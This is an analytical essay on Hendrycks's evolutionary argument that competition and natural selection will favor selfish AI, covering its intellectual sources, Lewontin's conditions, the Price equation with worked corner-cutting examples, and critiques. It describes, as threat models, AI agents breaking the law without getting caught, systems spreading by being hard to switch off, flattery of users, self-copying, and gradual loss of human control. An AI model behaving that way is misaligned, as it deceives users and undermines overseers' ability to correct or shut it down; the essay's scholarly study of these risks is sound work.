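# Generalized Darwinism and cultural evolution as sources of arguments about AI risk

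## The evolutionary argument about AI and where its parts come from

Generalized Darwinism is the claim that variation, inheritance and selection describe change in many domains besides biology, including languages, technologies, firms and scientific ideas. Some writers on AI risk use it to argue that competition will make AI systems evolve by natural selection, and that selection will make them selfish and dangerous to people. The English writer Samuel Butler published a version of this argument in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. The version people now debate comes from Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

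### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) combines the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. The argument has seven lines when the supporting steps are written out.

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Later AI systems resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of AI system spread more than others.
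4. So natural selection acts on AI systems.
5. Natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, and the circumstances in which it favors altruism mostly do not hold between AI systems and people.
6. Competition between companies and between states weakens the safety measures with which people might otherwise decide which systems spread.
7. So the most influential AI systems will be selfish.

By "selfish" Hendrycks means behavior that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything.

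Premises 1 to 3 are easy to satisfy. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems because companies, armies and private users want different things, and he thinks it unlikely that a single system will go from incompetent to omnipotent overnight. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers adapt old models, reuse architectures and training data, and imitate their rivals. His argument requires only some resemblance, so a model that a company trains from scratch still counts. Users adopt systems that are accurate and cheap, but Hendrycks adds that a system may also spread because it merely looks useful or is hard to switch off. For example, a system integrated into a company's daily operations is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to deactivate.

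The premises are so easy to meet that a table in Hendrycks's appendix lists musical genres, car designs, legal systems and political parties among the things that meet them. Meeting them is therefore not enough to make something a threat to humanity. Hendrycks acknowledges this and responds that car designs are not agents, political parties cannot exist without people, and other organisms mostly do not compete hard with humans, whereas AI agents could be dangerous on all three counts. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on AI systems' agency, independence and competitiveness, none of which premises 1 to 3 establish.

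Hendrycks best illustrates premises 5 and 6 with two companies, one that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has all of the first's options and more, so it will win a few contests that the first must forgo, and companies that want to win will copy it. Hendrycks argues that a careful developer cannot stop this alone, because others will build less scrupulous systems and outcompete it. He also describes a loop in which selfish systems loosen human control, which leaves more room for selection to favor selfish systems.

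Hendrycks's confidence varies. When he lays out the structure of the argument, he writes that natural selection "may be a dominant force", but in the conclusion he treats evolution by natural selection as certain once the basic conditions hold, with only its intensity left open. These statements are compatible because selection can occur without being dominant. Some selection among AI systems is close to undeniable, but whether it outweighs developers' deliberate choices is a much harder question. Hendrycks says the answer depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many varied ones there are, and how fiercely companies and states compete. A reader can therefore accept lines 1 to 4 completely and still give line 7 a low probability.

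Hendrycks presents this argument as a rival to an older account of AI risk, in which faulty training gives one very powerful system a bad goal and that system seizes control. In his account, many agents gradually erode human control without necessarily intending to. He therefore recommends both AI safety research and an agreement among companies and nations to reduce competitive pressure. He also advises against granting AI systems rights in the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems persist.

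### Two restatements

Later the same year, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) discussed the argument under the heading of an AI race, alongside military and corporate rivalry, and dealt with rogue AI separately. Their main example is the recommendation algorithm. A social media platform finds a format that hooks its users, refines it and drops the formats that fail to hold attention. Rival platforms copy the successful format or lose influence. The example is a good one, partly because no AI rebels against people in it. Managers make every decision, and users still end up worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people have only "nominal influence" over which AI systems get ahead, and they cite the history of two companies as evidence. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 to raise money. Some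 of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which came to believe that it too had to sell products.

The fullest restatement is in Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the Center for AI Safety's 2025 textbook, at the end of a chapter on collective action problems. Hendrycks calls variation, retention and differential fitness "necessary and sufficient" for evolution by natural selection. This claim is bolder than the one in the appendix to his earlier paper, which used a stricter list of conditions from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. On that list, a trait must itself help cause the differences in how much its bearers reproduce. The textbook also covers the Price equation, a formula for the change in a population's average trait, and conflict within a single system. For example, an AI agent may give parts of its task to sub-agents, whose aims may come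 to displace the aim that a person set.

Hendrycks writes in the textbook that evolutionary pressure drives safety-minded researchers to behave like their less careful competitors, but concedes that no actual selection takes place. The researchers change course because they foresee what would happen to them otherwise. Natural selection is an odd name for this. People who look ahead and change their conduct are learning, or adjusting to their circumstances, and students of cultural evolution call this kind of change guided variation. It may still lead to bad results, but a regulator can change what people expect far more easily than anyone can change the causes of death that drive selection in insects.

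The textbook's website states the idea in both a mild and a strong form. *Collective Action Problems*, the chapter page, says that generalized Darwinism may be "a useful lens" on how people could lose control over AI. *Evolutionary Pressures*, the section page, says that one should expect selfish AI systems by default.

### The basic concepts

Suppose 100 insects live on brown soil, half of them brown and half red. Birds spot the red ones more easily, so each brown insect leaves two surviving offspring and each red insect leaves one. If offspring take their parent's color, the next generation has 100 brown insects and 50 red ones. The brown share has risen from a half to two thirds, and after another generation it reaches four fifths. Hendrycks also uses this stock example, and the numbers here are invented to show what each ingredient does.

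**Variation** is the difference in color. If all the insects were brown, the birds would have nothing to sort. **Heredity** is the resemblance between parent and offspring. If a coin toss decided each offspring's color, brown insects would still have more young than red ones, but about half of every new generation would be red, so the advantage would never build up. **Fitness** is the rate at which a variant multiplies relative to others. Outside biology, it is the rate at which people or machines copy, keep or imitate the variant. **Selection** is the sorting that follows when fitness differs between variants. Variation, heredity and differences in fitness are called Lewontin's conditions, after the geneticist Richard Lewontin.

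Fitness here is a measure of how well something lasts and spreads, not a cause of its success, and it does not imply strength or merit. Sea sponges, as Hendrycks points out, are neither quick nor clever, yet they have lasted hundreds of millions of years. The French tune "Ah! vous dirai-je, Maman" survives from the eighteenth century as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", while most songs of its day have vanished, because it is easy to sing and hard to forget. Calling it fitter only restates that it survived. Likewise, the claim that the fittest AI systems will spread explains nothing until somebody shows which traits make people, or other machines, copy them.

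A **replicator** is an entity whose structure passes through many rounds of copying nearly intact. Genes are the standard example. A chain letter is another, since each recipient copies the text word for word, including the threat of bad luck that makes people copy it. A joke is a doubtful case, because people who retell one usually remember the point and make up new wording, so each teller rebuilds the joke rather than copying it. A file of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves, is as clear an example of a replicator as any. A style of training that engineers learn from a rival's published paper is more like the joke.

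Inheritance can also run in different directions. **Vertical transmission** is inheritance from parent to offspring, as with eye color or a family recipe. **Horizontal transmission** is acquisition from unrelated contemporaries, as with slang or the common cold. Both are common in AI development. A company transmits traits vertically when it adapts last year's model into this year's, and horizontally when it builds its own version of a competitor's popular feature. Hendrycks draws nearly this contrast when he separates the direct copying of code from imitation by developers who have only heard about a successful model. The history of web browsers in his 2023 paper shows why the direction matters. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome, so Chrome's traits spread into a rival's product line. Someone who tracked only the descendants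 of each company's own browser would miss that spread.

### Where the ideas come from

Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines" appeared in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, noted that pocket watches had descended from bulky clocks, and predicted that people would one day stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people. He saw that people were breeding the machines, improving their own successors year by year. He did not expect the machines to be cruel and thought that domesticated humans would probably live rather well, but he urged his readers to destroy every machine immediately.

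Butler had an analogy but no theory of how it worked. In 1960, the American psychologist Donald Campbell supplied a general mechanism in an article on "blind variation and selective retention" in creative thought. He argued that a mind produces variations without knowing which will succeed, tests them, and keeps the ones that pass, and that scientific discovery and biological evolution are both instances of this procedure. Hendrycks echoes Campbell's title by writing "retention" where biologists write "heredity", but he drops the word "blind". The omission matters because engineers do not vary their designs at random.

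In his 1970 essay "The Units of Selection", Lewontin reduced natural selection to three principles, stated without reference to genes or organisms. He used them to compare levels of life, asking which biological entities, from molecules and cells to individuals and whole populations, satisfy them. Stated this generally, the principles apply, at least in theory, to anything that varies and reproduces, and later writers used them more widely.

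The argument takes its most famous word, "selfish," from *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by the British zoologist Richard Dawkins. Dawkins described genes as replicators and bodies as the vehicles that genes build, and he called a gene selfish if its effects promote its own copying. He also proposed the meme, a unit of culture that he treated as a replicator. His essay "Universal Darwinism" (1983) argues that if complex, well-adapted life exists on other planets, natural selection must have produced it. The essay contains no theory of firms or software, although its title now suggests one to most readers.

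Social scientists meanwhile built more complex theories. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter took as their unit the routine, a firm's regular way of doing something. Profitable firms grow and their routines grow with them, while firms in trouble search for better routines, so the model includes deliberate search as well as selection. Nelson and Winter were happy to call their theory Lamarckian, after the naturalist who held that organisms pass on traits acquired during life. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled culture as a whole in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the founding text of dual-inheritance theory, which treats genes and culture as two interacting systems of inheritance. They wrote separate mathematical models for guided variation, for people's biases about whom and what to copy, and for natural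 selection among cultural variants. Selection is only one of these forces, and the others can overpower it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized the abstract reading in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where he described natural selection as an algorithm that runs on any material with the right structure. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen wrote the most careful defense of generalized Darwinism, *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010). They argue that the general principles never explain a case by themselves, and that an investigator must add the details of how inheritance and selection work in that domain.

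Hendrycks drew unevenly on this family. The reference list of his 2023 paper includes Campbell, Lewontin, Dawkins, Dennett and an earlier book by Hodgson. It omits the books by Nelson and Winter, Boyd and Richerson, and Hodgson and Knudsen, though it includes later overviews by Nelson and by the cultural evolutionist Alex Mesoudi. The omission is unfortunate because the writers of the missing books worked hardest on inheritance through learning and design, which is mostly how AI systems inherit.

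### The writers on AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought evolution into the discussion of advanced AI in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined competition among future minds eliminating whatever gives no competitive advantage, including leisure, play and possibly consciousness. He thought that only a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, could reliably prevent this. "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), a widely read essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes multipolar traps, in which each competitor sacrifices something valuable to gain an edge and all end up worse off with no edge. Both arguments depend on competition, not on Lewontin's conditions, and would be unaffected if biologists rejected generalized Darwinism.

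In 2023, Hendrycks tied this worry to a formal list of conditions. The Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn published *The Darwinian Trap*, a book for general readers, in 2024. He calls selection pressures "Darwinian demons" when they reward short-sighted behavior that has bad results for everyone, and he finds them in overfishing, creative accounting and the race to build AI.

The most recent version of the argument comes from evolutionary biology. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theorist of major evolutionary transitions, published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In the abstract, reposted by The Living Library, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They separate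 "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, emphasizes evolution's tendency to produce "selfish" actors, so premise 5 is unchanged in this version. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between the two scenarios useful but object that regulators cannot act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

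In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry answers that AI systems are domesticated and still far from a dangerous Darwinian regime. He agrees with his opponents, however, that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking and less fixation on the threshold of human-level intelligence. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite Hendrycks in support and call it alarming that an expert on AI safety and a founder of the theory of major transitions share an "intuition" that calls for immediate regulation. This agreement is some evidence for their view, but it would be stronger if they had not been reading Hendrycks. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, which are evidence that does not depend on intuition.

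The bluntest denial of Premise 5 comes from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). The paper accepts that natural selection promotes selfishness, but argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which yields systems that are submissive and flatter their users. Hendrycks had already listed flattery as a way for a system to spread by seeming useful when it is not. Both sides therefore predict flattery but disagree about whether it is the opposite of selfishness or an early case of it.

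Others have begun to replace the verbal argument with models. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to AI systems that design their successors. It assumes that people will, at least initially, decide which lineages receive computing power. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection can favor a mixture of self-directed behavior and behavior that benefits people, but only while AI lineages depend enough on people to restore them after losses, and people direct that help accurately enough toward the systems that benefit them. Below a minimum accuracy, the beneficial behavior disappears. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) focuses on premise 2, because a system that can choose how to improve itself no longer inherits its traits the way an insect inherits its color.

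The table sets each line of Hendrycks's argument beside the field that supplied it and the quarrel in that field that most affects it.

| Line of the argument | Where it comes from | The dispute that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems differ | Population genetics; Campbell's psychology of discovery | Does selection explain much when designers produce the variants with a purpose in mind? |
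| 2. Later systems resemble earlier ones | Replicator theory; cultural evolution | Does cumulative evolution need faithful copying, or can traits persist although each learner or designer rebuilds them? |
| 3. Some kinds spread more | Evolutionary biology; evolutionary economics | Is fitness more than a record of what happened to spread? |
| 4. So natural selection acts on AI | Lewontin's conditions; generalized Darwinism | Are the three conditions enough, and does the abstract scheme explain anything without details from the domain? |
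| 5. Selection favors selfishness | Dawkins's view of the gene; the debate over levels of selection | Does "selfish" copying imply selfish conduct, and when does selection among groups favor cooperation? |
| 6. Competition weakens safety measures | The evolutionary economics of firms; game theory | Do markets weed out firms strongly enough, or do managers and regulators steer? |
| 7. The most influential AI systems will be selfish | The study of domestication, of major transitions and of harmful culture | Do human breeders keep control, as Boudry holds, or does an open ecosystem take over, as Müller and colleagues fear? |

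## The conditions for natural selection and the Price equation

Line 4 of Hendrycks's argument goes from three observations about AI systems to the conclusion that natural selection acts on them. That step relies on Lewontin's conditions, which Lewontin stated in more than one form. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, listed three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behavior.
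2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations, so fitness itself is heritable.

While all three hold, he wrote, the population will evolve.

Lewontin required very little else. Inheritance could run through genes, other parts of the cell or culture. Resources did not have to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The individuals did not have to be alive either. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows copying, ordinary strands took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so the mutant took over. Given such examples, it is reasonable to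 ask whether software can also meet the conditions.

The version that appeared in a 1985 collection requires that individuals vary, that the variation is partly heritable, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring, immediately or in later generations. Unlike the 1970 version, it requires offspring to resemble their parents only in the trait, so fitness can change from one generation to the next. Suppose cheap AI models outsell expensive ones this year, so developers make next year's models cheap too, but by then buyers no longer care about price. Cheapness has evolved by natural selection on the later version but not on the 1970 version, because selling well did not carry over to the successors. The later version is the one most people have in mind, and Lewontin called its conditions "necessary as well as sufficient", a claim that Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution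 and Natural Selection* quotes and disputes.

### When the conditions hold and nothing changes

The chapter's counterexample has four animals, two large and two small, which reproduce asexually. The large ones leave three offspring between them, two large and one small. The small ones leave one small offspring. So the animals vary in size, offspring mostly resemble their parents, and large animals reproduce more. Yet the next generation again has two large animals and two small ones, because the small offspring of a large parent cancels out the large animals' reproductive advantage.

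Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, discusses a larger case from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve individuals have a wealth of 2, 1.67 or 1.33, four at each level, and the richer ones leave more offspring on average. Heritability here means the slope of the line that best predicts offspring's wealth from their parents'. With a slope of 0, a parent's wealth does not help predict its children's. With a slope of 1, the children of two parents differ, on average, by as much as the parents do. The slope in Brandon's case is high, at 0.74, yet the next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth, because some children end up poorer than their parents. Lewontin's conditions don't rule this out, because they concern only the slope of the line and not its height.

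Heritability can also hold across a population but fail among the individuals with the most offspring. In another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, three short individuals leave one short offspring each, and two tall ones leave one tall offspring each. A third tall individual leaves seven, of which four are tall and three short. Tall individuals have more offspring, and tall parents tend to have tall offspring, but average height does not change. An AI developer could easily create this pattern by heavily correcting the successors of its best-selling model, because so many people use it, while leaving the successors of its obscure models uncorrected.

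Counting offspring per individual can miss differences in how fast types reproduce. Suppose every A and every B splits into two, but the As split daily and the Bs every second day. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, so the types do not differ in fitness on Lewontin's later version, but after two days an equal mixture has become two-thirds A. Companies that replace their models every three months differ in this way from companies that replace them every year, so AI "offspring" have to be counted per unit of time.

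Godfrey-Smith does not throw the conditions out. He regards them as approximations that work in most ordinary cases, and he thinks people ask too much of them when they want one short formula to be both a definition and a recipe. His definition is that evolution by natural selection is change in a population due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. His recipe assumes that generations do not overlap, and it names three conditions that together are sufficient for a trait to evolve by natural selection:

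1. The trait varies.
2. The trait goes together with the number of offspring, and this is partly because the trait helps to cause the difference.
3. The variation is heritable, and offspring inherit it without directional bias.

Hendrycks adopts this more exact statement in his appendix, with some changes of wording. He replaces the number of offspring with the "quantity of information" that individuals leave, so that the statement also covers things without countable offspring. He writes that the variation "can be retained" where Godfrey-Smith writes that it is heritable and inherited, and he changes "directional bias" to "developmental bias". Under either wording, a developer who trains each new model to cut fewer corners than the last adds the sort of bias that the third condition excludes, so Hendrycks's statement does not cover AI lineages that developers deliberately correct. Selection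 may still act on those lineages, because Godfrey-Smith offers the recipe as sufficient, not necessary. But nobody can infer from the recipe which way they will change.

### The Price equation

Working out how much correction would cancel selection requires measuring both in the same units. George Price, an American chemist who taught himself population genetics, published an equation for doing this in the early 1970s. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives it from a few definitions.

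Sort a population into types, and label them i. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, has trait value zᵢ, and has fitness wᵢ, the number of descendants per member. The population's average trait is z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ and its average fitness is w̄ = Σqᵢwᵢ. After one round of reproduction, the share of the new population that descends from type i is qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. This is a share by ancestry, and it counts those descendants whatever they are like. Their average trait is zᵢ′. The change in the population's average trait is then

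Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ splits this into two sums:

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

In the first sum only the shares change, and every type keeps its parents' trait. In the second, the descendants of each type depart from their parents. Now replace qᵢ′ with qᵢwᵢ/w̄. The first sum becomes the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄, all divided by w̄. An average of products minus the product of the averages is a covariance, which is positive when high values of one quantity go with high values of the other. The second sum becomes the average of wᵢ times Δzᵢ, divided by w̄, where Δzᵢ is short for zᵢ′ − zᵢ. So

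Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first part is the selection term and the second is the transmission term. The derivation doesn't depend on genes, or even on offspring resembling their parents. As Frank stresses, the transmission term includes everything the selection term leaves out, from mutation to a lightning strike. Splitting the transmission term again separates selection among groups from selection within them.

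### Two populations of corner-cutting agents

Suppose 80% of deployed AI agents score 0.2 on some measure of corner-cutting, and the other 20% score 0.7. The careful agents have fitness 1, meaning that companies will run one successor next year for each careful agent running now. The corner-cutters have fitness 2, perhaps because they finish jobs faster. The average score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, and average fitness is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

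If every successor is an exact copy, the corner-cutters' share rises from 20% to 0.4/1.2, or one third, and the average score rises to about 0.367. If developers instead retrain every successor to score 0.10 lower than its predecessor, the corner-cutters' descendants still grow to a third of the population, but they score 0.6 and the careful agents' descendants score 0.1. The average falls to about 0.267.

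| Symbol | Meaning | Exact copies | Every successor retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| z̄ | Average corner-cutting score at the start | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| w̄ | Average fitness | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cov(w,z) | How far high scores go with high fitness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Cov(w,z)/w̄ | Selection term | +0.067 | +0.067 |
| Δz | Successor's score minus predecessor's | 0 | −0.10 |
| E(wΔz) | Average of Δz, each type counting in proportion to its fitness | 0 | −0.12 |
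| E(wΔz)/w̄ | Transmission term | 0 | −0.10 |
| Δz̄ | Total change in the average score | +0.067 | −0.033 |

Selection is equally strong in both populations, and both meet Lewontin's conditions. Heritability in the retrained population is perfect, with a slope of exactly 1, because the gap of 0.5 between the two types is unchanged. Animal breeders predict change with a simpler formula, the selection differential (here 0.067) times the heritability. This gives a predicted rise of 0.067 in both populations, but the average in the retrained population falls.

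The result depends on everyone retraining. If only half the developers of each type retrained, the transmission term would be −0.05 and the average would rise to about 0.317. New designs also affect the average. Benjamin Kerr and Godfrey-Smith extended the equation to populations in which some members have no ancestors, and Frank gives a simplified form of their result. If nobody retrains anything but a quarter of next year's agents are new designs that score 0.1, the other three quarters raise the average by 0.05, the new designs lower it by 0.05, and it stays at 0.30.

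The Price equation does not uniquely determine what fraction of a change selection caused. Suppose developers retrain only the corner-cutters' successors, by 0.30. The average again falls to 0.267, and on the standard split selection contributes +0.067 and transmission −0.10. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a split in which fitness does not weight the transmission term, because he thinks transmission should be a fact about inheritance alone. On his version selection contributes +0.027 and transmission −0.06, for the same total. Godfrey-Smith replies that a third quantity, the tendency of fitter types to change more or less in transmission, belongs equally to selection and transmission, so each formula has simply assigned it to one of them. Here that quantity is −0.04, and it exists because developers retrained the agents that were spreading. I don't see that biology settles which term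 should include it, and an AI developer would regard retraining those agents as good practice.

### Fisher's theorem

Hendrycks's argument also requires strong selection. In 1930, before the Price equation, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published the classic result about the strength of selection, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Stated exactly, the change in average fitness that natural selection causes directly, by changing gene frequencies while the genes' average effects stay fixed, equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. When generations are separate, as they are here, that variance is divided by average fitness. The additive part of an organism's fitness is the sum of the average effects of its genes, which leaves out effects that depend on particular combinations of genes.

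Fisher's theorem follows from the selection term. Let the trait z be the additive part of fitness, g. An organism's fitness is then g plus a remainder that, by construction, does not covary with g. So Cov(w,g) equals Var(g), and the selection term is Var(g)/w̄. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists Fisher's theorem among the results derivable from Price's equation, with a caution and a reference to recent work by the mathematician Warren Ewens.

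Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness caused directly by natural selection, so it doesn't prove that average fitness must rise, as readers often assume. Frank explains that Fisher assigned the rest of the change to the "environment", which includes every other cause. If a fixed number of customers choose among AI agents, average fitness stays at 1 however strong selection is, because each agent's gains worsen the environment for the others.

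Hendrycks more loosely lists the variety of AI systems among the factors that intensify selection. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but Fisher's theorem concerns variance in fitness, not variety in general. A thousand agents with different names and voices add nothing to that variance if companies copy them all at the same rate. The two types in the example contribute a variance of 0.16, which raises average fitness by 0.133 if their fitnesses stay fixed. The theorem also includes only additive variance. Copying a file of weights passes on every combination of features intact, so all of the variance counts. But when an engineer builds one feature from a rival's model into another model, the feature may lose the advantage it had in the original. Because the theorem concerns only fitness, whether fitness goes with corner-cutting has to be measured separately.

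### Explanation or bookkeeping

The Price equation is true by definition, and its critics think this makes it nearly useless. Matthijs van Veelen, an economist who works on evolutionary theory, and his colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it a mirage that fools biologists into thinking they have built a model. Frank, who reports both criticisms, says he had called the equation a mathematical tautology years earlier without meaning it as a criticism, since much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more revealing way. He thinks the critics have confused a general theory of selection with models of particular cases.

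According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from properties of the population. The example illustrates this, since customers with the same preferences would have moved the average by less than 0.01 if corner-cutters had made up 2% of agents instead of 20%.

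The equation is also of little use for forecasting. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to people who learn songs from one another, and notes that both sides contain only what the investigator already knew. The covariance may change in the next generation, so predicting further requires additional assumptions. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* shows that with only two types, the average determines the whole distribution, so one can repeat the calculation for later generations if one knows the fitnesses. In the retrained population, the same first round can be followed by different results in the second. If the fitnesses stay at 1 and 2, a second round of selection and retraining lowers the average from 0.267 to 0.25. If the corner-cutters' fitness jumps to 4 because rivals rush to copy them, the average rises to 0.333.

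Defenders mostly concede this but value the equation for other reasons. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, holds that it matters as a general theory of selection and only secondarily as a predictor. The philosopher Victor Luque treats it as a "generalization sketch", Thomas Kuhn's term for a formula like Newton's F = ma, which describes no pendulum or planet until someone specifies the force. This reading is attractive because it explains how an equation can organize a field while predicting nothing alone, but accepting it means conceding most of van Veelen's practical complaint. His more recent work, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, generalizes the equation into a family of versions and warns that an investigator can choose one with too few or too many terms for the case, just as a statistician can fit the wrong curve.

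A covariance also doesn't show that the trait caused the difference in reproduction. *Natural Selection beyond Life* notes that chance can inflate the selection term. If the corner-cutters doubled only because a fire closed their competitor's data center, every number in the table would stay the same, but by Godfrey-Smith's causal condition there would be no natural selection for corner-cutting. The same would be true if they spread because they happened to be cheaper. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* recounts how Okasha and Jun Otsuka have tried to interpret the equation causally, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods for working out what would happen if someone intervened and changed the trait. These methods require causal knowledge from outside the equation, so Godfrey-Smith seems right that the causal condition has to be stated in words.

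The critics are right about forecasting, since we can't use an identity to predict whether AI systems will cut more corners in five years. But Frank is right about the equation's use, because it helps us find inferences that leave out a term, such as "selection favors corner-cutting, so corner-cutting will increase."

### What meeting the conditions establishes about AI

Hendrycks writes that Lewontin's conditions "establish" that natural selection would be present and would distort the AI population, and that this makes AI risk a question of degree. The claim that selection would be present is fair. Even Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, accept that AI development meets the minimal definition. They object that an evolutionary process can meet that definition and still be more or less Darwinian, and that Hendrycks leaves open where new variation in AI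 will come from.

The claim about distortion does not follow from Lewontin's conditions, which do not establish that a trait is harmful, that the trait itself makes companies copy the systems that have it, or that the transmission term is too weak to offset the effect of that copying. Hendrycks is right that degree is what matters, but in this example degree also determines whether the agents get worse, as they do with a correction of 0.05 per generation, or better, as they do with 0.10.

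Hendrycks has a good reply, which is that competition also affects how much developers correct their agents, because careful developers may lose out to less scrupulous rivals. Suppose half the developers of each type retrain their agents, and retrained agents leave a quarter fewer successors. After one round, retrained lines have fallen from 50% of the population to about 43%. Retraining has become a trait under selection, and the transmission term will weaken as retraining disappears. This does not happen if safer agents keep their customers or if a regulator makes everyone retrain.

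People could measure these things. Frank points out that one can run the equation backward, working out the fitnesses from two populations and the lines of descent between them. For AI, that would take lists of the agents in use at two dates, a record of which earlier agents developers built the later ones from, and a test of corner-cutting given to both sets. Researchers could then tell whether the systems that spread were the ones that cut corners, and how far developers had corrected the successors. Finding out whether corner-cutting was why they spread would still take an experiment, such as offering customers two agents that differ only in corner-cutting.

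## Whether an abstract Darwinian scheme explains anything

Measurement could show which AI traits have spread, but Hendrycks argues that one can predict some basic traits of future AI agents without knowing how engineers will build them. He points out that people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity, and that biologists had a theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. The eclipses are a poor precedent, because Babylonian astronomers predicted them from centuries of records of earlier eclipses, and nobody has such records for advanced AI. Hendrycks relies instead on the generality of Darwinism, which he says writers have applied to ideas, economics, cosmology and quantum physics. Scholars, above all economists, have long disputed how much Darwinism explains outside biology.

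### The case for generalizing

In *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism*, Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues (2008) argue that variation, inheritance and selection are general principles, like the laws of motion, and not an analogy with genes. The laws of motion apply to planets, rockets and billiard balls despite their differences in size. An analogy is more limited. Their example is the Phillips Machine, which imitates the flow of money through an economy with water in tubes and helps only where money happens to behave like water. On this view, it is no objection that firms lack DNA. Many biologists count prions as replicators, even though these misfolded proteins, which make normal proteins misfold on contact, work quite differently from DNA.

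The principles apply to what Aldrich and colleagues call complex population systems, whose members are similar but not identical. The members use up materials and energy, cannot reach all the resources around them at once, and can keep solutions to their problems and pass them on. These conditions are stricter than those in Lewontin's 1970 version, which did not require scarcity, and cosmology does not seem to meet them. AI agents plausibly do, since they need computing power and their developers compete for customers.

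Aldrich and colleagues are also stricter than Hendrycks about inheritance. They count the spread of laughter through a room as diffusion, because each person hears a signal and does something they could already do. In replication, the recipient gains a new capacity that it can pass on. If users share a prompt that makes any chatbot flatter them, that is diffusion, since the chatbots have gained no new capacity. If a company trains its next model on the output of a flattering one, the new model acquires a disposition that its own successors can inherit, so this is replication and starts a lineage. Hendrycks does not need to separate these cases, because he accepts any resemblance between one generation and the next as retention.

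Even where the principles apply, natural selection alone cannot explain why, for example, some birds are dull and others colorful. The explanation also requires knowing about predators in one case and competition for mates in the other. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why we need a generalized Darwinism*, hold that the principles are always necessary for explaining such systems but never sufficient, and that human intentions do not prevent their use. According to *Toward Generalized Evolutionism*, their insistence on the general scheme overshadowed the more specific arguments of *Darwin's Conjecture*. That is a pity, because by their own account much of the explanation has to come from the specific arguments.

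### Economic change with its own mechanisms

The German economist Ulrich Witt, in *Generic Features of Evolution and Its Continuity*, calls it problematic to borrow concepts from biology to explain change in other domains. He proposes instead the continuity hypothesis, which holds that natural selection produced human beings, with their wants, limits and ability to learn. Economic change continues within those bounds but has its own mechanisms, chiefly the invention and spread of new things. The economist Christian Cordes also starts from inherited human behavior. Soft drinks are a simple example of this approach. People evolved a liking for sweet food when it was scarce, which explains a good deal about what soft-drink companies sell. This explanation applies Darwin's theory to the human species and does not require soft drinks themselves to evolve by natural selection.

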